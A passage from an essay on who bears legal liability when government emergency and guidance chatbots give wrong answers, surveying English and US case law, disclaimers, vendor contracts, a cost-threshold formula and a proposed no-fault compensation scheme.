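English courts have allowed claims for careless statements since *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). To recover financial losses, a claimant generally has to show that the person giving the information assumed responsibility for it, knowing roughly who would use it and for what purpose. An anonymous user of a national chatbot might struggle to show this for a general answer about flood grants.

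*Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018) is a better precedent for a physical injury claim. A hospital receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would have to wait four or five hours, although a nurse would have seen him within 30 minutes. He left after 19 minutes and suffered permanent brain damage that prompt treatment would have prevented. The Supreme Court held that the hospital had a duty not to give him misleading information about waiting times. The receptionist needed no medical training to answer accurately, and an accurate answer about an evacuation order likewise requires only the current record.

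However, the man in *Darnley* was already the hospital's patient, whereas a household in Tewkesbury has no comparable relationship with the Government Digital Service. In *N v Poole Borough Council* (2019) and *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that public authorities generally have no duty to protect people from dangers they did not create, though they can owe one if they assume responsibility for someone or make matters worse. The Court of Appeal had found such a duty in *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), where an ambulance service repeatedly said that an ambulance was on its way, but it came so late that the patient would have done better to travel by car.

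These cases suggest that telling people "you don't need to leave" exposes the operator to more legal risk than telling them "I can't see evacuation orders". The first answer may persuade a family to stay, while the second leaves them no worse off than if they had not asked. The law therefore encourages operators to build chatbots that disclose when they lack information, though this does little for a family that needed it.

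Another route in public law is legitimate expectation. If a public body makes a clear and unqualified promise about how it will treat someone, a court can sometimes hold it to that promise. This might help a tenant who was promised a flood grant by a council's chatbot, but only if the council has the legal power to pay it. It wouldn't help the injured resident, because "there is no evacuation order" is a statement of fact rather than a promise, and because the usual remedy is a fresh decision, not damages.

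The Human Rights Act 1998 could matter more after a death, because it lets people sue public authorities for breaching the right to life, which can include a duty to warn of known dangers. In *Budayeva v Russia* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights found a breach where authorities had failed to warn a town about mudslides. A family would have to show a serious failure in the warning system as a whole, so one wrong chatbot answer probably wouldn't be enough if sirens and phone alerts had worked.

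### Official answers that don't bind the agency

People rely on official explanations even where they can't legally do so. US law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky studied this for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that recommends improvements to administrative procedure. For *Automated Agencies* (2023), they examined official tools such as the immigration service's chatbot, Emma, which had answered more than 35 million inquiries, and interviewed the officials responsible.

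Blank and Osofsky use the word "simplexity" for explanations that make complicated law sound simple without changing the law itself. For example, the Interactive Tax Assistant of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) told users that artificial teeth were a deductible medical expense but left out conditions in the statute. In *Automating Federal Agencies*, they point out that a taxpayer who follows such an answer may later owe both the unpaid tax and a penalty.

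Some officials said users didn't really rely on the tools, because the tools gave only general information. All agreed that users could not rely on them as a matter of law. One official argued that the content could never be inaccurate because staff approved every answer, and that the worst a tool could do was choose the wrong topic. This argument was optimistic even for scripted answers, and it can't apply to a chatbot whose LLM writes sentences that nobody has approved.

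UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain* (2025) reports that two or three employees typically build and maintain a tool that millions of people consult. The tools aren't always updated when the law changes, so some users get outdated advice.

Blank and Osofsky proposed binding an agency to an answer it gives everyone in the same form, provided that the user reasonably relied on the answer and it doesn't conflict with formal law. They would not bind the agency to answers based on facts the user enters, because those facts may be wrong or dishonest. A user could still cite either kind of answer to avoid a penalty.

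This division doesn't suit emergency chatbots very well. A RAG system rarely gives everyone the same words, even in a general answer. A resident also gains nothing by giving a false address to ask about a fire, whereas a taxpayer might enter false facts to get a favourable answer. The proposal would work best for pinned notices and official orders that software copies word for word, because an official has approved those sentences.

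ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) recommends that agencies let users obtain a dated written record of the conversation and consider whether good-faith reliance should be a defence against penalties. It also recommends that an agency say prominently if it reserves the right to depart from its tool's answers. The UNC School of Law notes that ACUS did not adopt the proposal to protect people who reasonably rely on wrong advice. ACUS's recommendations also aren't binding. A written record would still help an injured resident, who may otherwise have no proof of what she read.

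People who use a consumer chatbot to deal with a government are in an even weaker position. Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address*, drawing on a December 2026 report by Australia's ABC, describes a New South Wales company that wanted to challenge the seizure of $80,000 worth of fireworks. The company asked ChatGPT how to apply to the state's Industrial Relations Commission and, one day before the deadline, sent its application to the address ChatGPT gave. The address didn't exist, and the company received no delivery failure notice.

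Commissioner Julian Arndt refused to treat the application as valid or to extend the deadline, and called the case a "fairly straightforward demonstration of the risk" of trusting a chatbot without enough checking. The company may also have to pay more than $100,000 to destroy the fireworks.

Arndt disagreed with Rivers about whether a user should have checked the answer, but the two disputes were different. Moffatt sued the company that ran the chatbot, while Inland Fireworks wanted a public body to excuse an error by someone else's product. If the commission's own chatbot had given the wrong address, Inland Fireworks would have had a much better argument for more time. So would a flood survivor who missed an aid deadline because the agency's own chatbot was wrong.

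### Disclaimers and vendor contracts

A disclaimer can make it less reasonable for a user to rely on an answer. The claim in *Hedley Byrne* failed because the bank had given its opinion "without responsibility". But under English law a business or public authority cannot use a notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and a notice that covers other losses must be fair or reasonable.

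Disclaimers also work badly as warnings. MyCity's page told people not to use its answers as professional advice, but the chatbot said they could. The tax assistant's notice says its answers are not "written advice" under section 6404(f) of the tax code, which few taxpayers will understand. *How Should the Government's Automated Legal Guidance Evolve?*, by Blank and Osofsky, cites research by Emily Cauble showing that some people overestimate how much such notices protect them, while others underestimate it. Blank and Osofsky conclude that agencies are trying "to have it both ways" by inviting people to use the tools without vouching for the answers.

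A vendor contract mainly determines whether the agency or the vendor pays in the end. Software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees. If a county pays $50,000 a year and a court awards an injured family $2 million, such a cap would leave the county to pay at least $1.95 million. The table shows how disclaimers and contracts would affect each claim.

| Claim | Effect of a disclaimer | Effect of a vendor contract |
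|---|---|---|
| US estoppel | Weakens a claim that would usually fail anyway | Little or none |
| Federal Tort Claims Act | Makes reliance harder to prove, but doesn't excuse a failure to maintain the system | The Act doesn't cover a contractor's negligence, so the agency may blame the vendor |
| US state negligence claim | Makes reliance harder to prove | Divides the cost between the county and the vendor |
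| English claim for injury | Can't exclude liability, but may affect what the user could reasonably believe | Lets the authority recover some of its costs |
| English claim for financial loss | Can defeat the claim if the notice is fair or reasonable | The same |
| Legitimate expectation | Usually defeats the claim, because the promise is no longer unqualified | None |

A resident harmed by a wrong answer did not sign the contract between the government and the chatbot vendor, so the contract's liability cap doesn't stop her from suing the vendor directly. The vendor doesn't automatically share the government's immunity, but it may have a defence if it followed the government's detailed specifications.

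A US court would also have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on a mushroom guide, and a federal appeals court refused to treat the information in a book as a product. But in *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the same court had upheld a product liability verdict against the maker of an aviation chart, even though the chart's error came from the government procedure it reproduced. A vendor that turns an official evacuation map into instructions for one address looks more like the chart maker than the book publisher.

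### Whether liability would improve chatbots

The argument for liability is that agencies will be more careful if they have to pay for errors. Blank and Osofsky similarly think that officials would write answers more cautiously if the answers were binding. The argument against liability is that agencies will withdraw useful chatbots, because they could owe damages for a wrong answer no matter how many right ones the chatbot gave.

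The earlier rule for answering helps to compare these arguments if the agency's money replaces the resident's harm. Let *b* be what the agency saves when the chatbot answers instead of a call-taker, and let *L* be the average amount it pays in damages for each wrong answer. An agency that cared only about its budget would let the chatbot answer when

*p* > 1 − *b*/*L*

Suppose an answer saves $5, and one wrong answer in 10,000 leads to a death for which a court awards $5 million. Then *L*, the average liability per wrong answer, is $500, and the chatbot should answer only if it is at least 99% likely to be right. If damages are capped at $100,000 per person, as they are for Texas counties, *L* falls to $10 and the threshold to 50%. With full immunity, the agency would save money by answering every question, however unreliable the answers were.

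Liability influences officials less than the formula implies. Officials care about more than their budgets, and many would be horrified by a death whether or not anyone sued. Damages also often come from a general fund or an insurer, so the team that runs the chatbot may not pay them.

The fear that liability would lead agencies to withdraw their chatbots has some support. Blank and Osofsky report that the IRS tightly limits the questions its assistant answers because it is worried about mistakes, even though users can't hold the IRS to those answers. Liability could make other agencies equally cautious. This would help if a chatbot with no evacuation data stopped answering questions about evacuation, but people would lose useful advice if the agency also removed answers about smoke or first aid. If an agency withdrew its chatbot entirely, people might turn to consumer chatbots, which the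 agency can't correct.

The liability rules for 911 centres offer a possible compromise. Counties kept answering 911 calls after *De Long*, and many states now protect 911 centres from claims for ordinary negligence but not for gross negligence. A similar rule for chatbots could protect an agency that tested its system and reacted quickly to faults, while leaving it liable if it ignored a broken alert feed for hours. This would discourage the worst conduct without exposing agencies to a lawsuit over every wrong answer, but residents injured by ordinary negligence would get no compensation.

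### Compensation without fault

Some governments already compensate people for certain injuries without asking who was careless. The United States funds payments for vaccine injuries through a tax on each dose, and the UK makes a fixed payment to people severely disabled by certain vaccines. New Zealand covers almost all accidental injuries, but in return people generally can't sue for compensatory damages.

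A compensation scheme for emergency chatbots could pay anyone who was seriously injured after acting on an answer, if the log shows that the answer contradicted an official order in force at the time. Nobody would have to prove that the agency was negligent or settle whether the vendor, the website or the LLM caused the error. The agency would have to keep each answer with the alert record the system used, which would mean storing some people's addresses for as long as they could make a claim.

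It would still be hard to prove that the answer influenced the person's decision. The scheme could presume that it did if the person had asked about evacuation shortly before the injury, unless there was evidence of a later warning. The scheme would then pay some people who would have stayed anyway, but it would spare grieving families a long argument about what the person was thinking.

The scheme would also treat similar people differently. It would compensate someone who stayed because a chatbot was wrong, but not a neighbour who waited two hours for a helpline that never answered. A government could reduce this unfairness by also covering wrong answers from its phone staff, though unanswered calls would still be excluded.

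A central fund would do little to make chatbots safer if the agencies responsible paid nothing into it. Each agency could therefore pay part of every claim from its own budget, up to a limit low enough that the claims from a single emergency wouldn't force it to close the service. Publishing the cause of each error with the payment would also let other agencies look for the same fault in their own chatbots.
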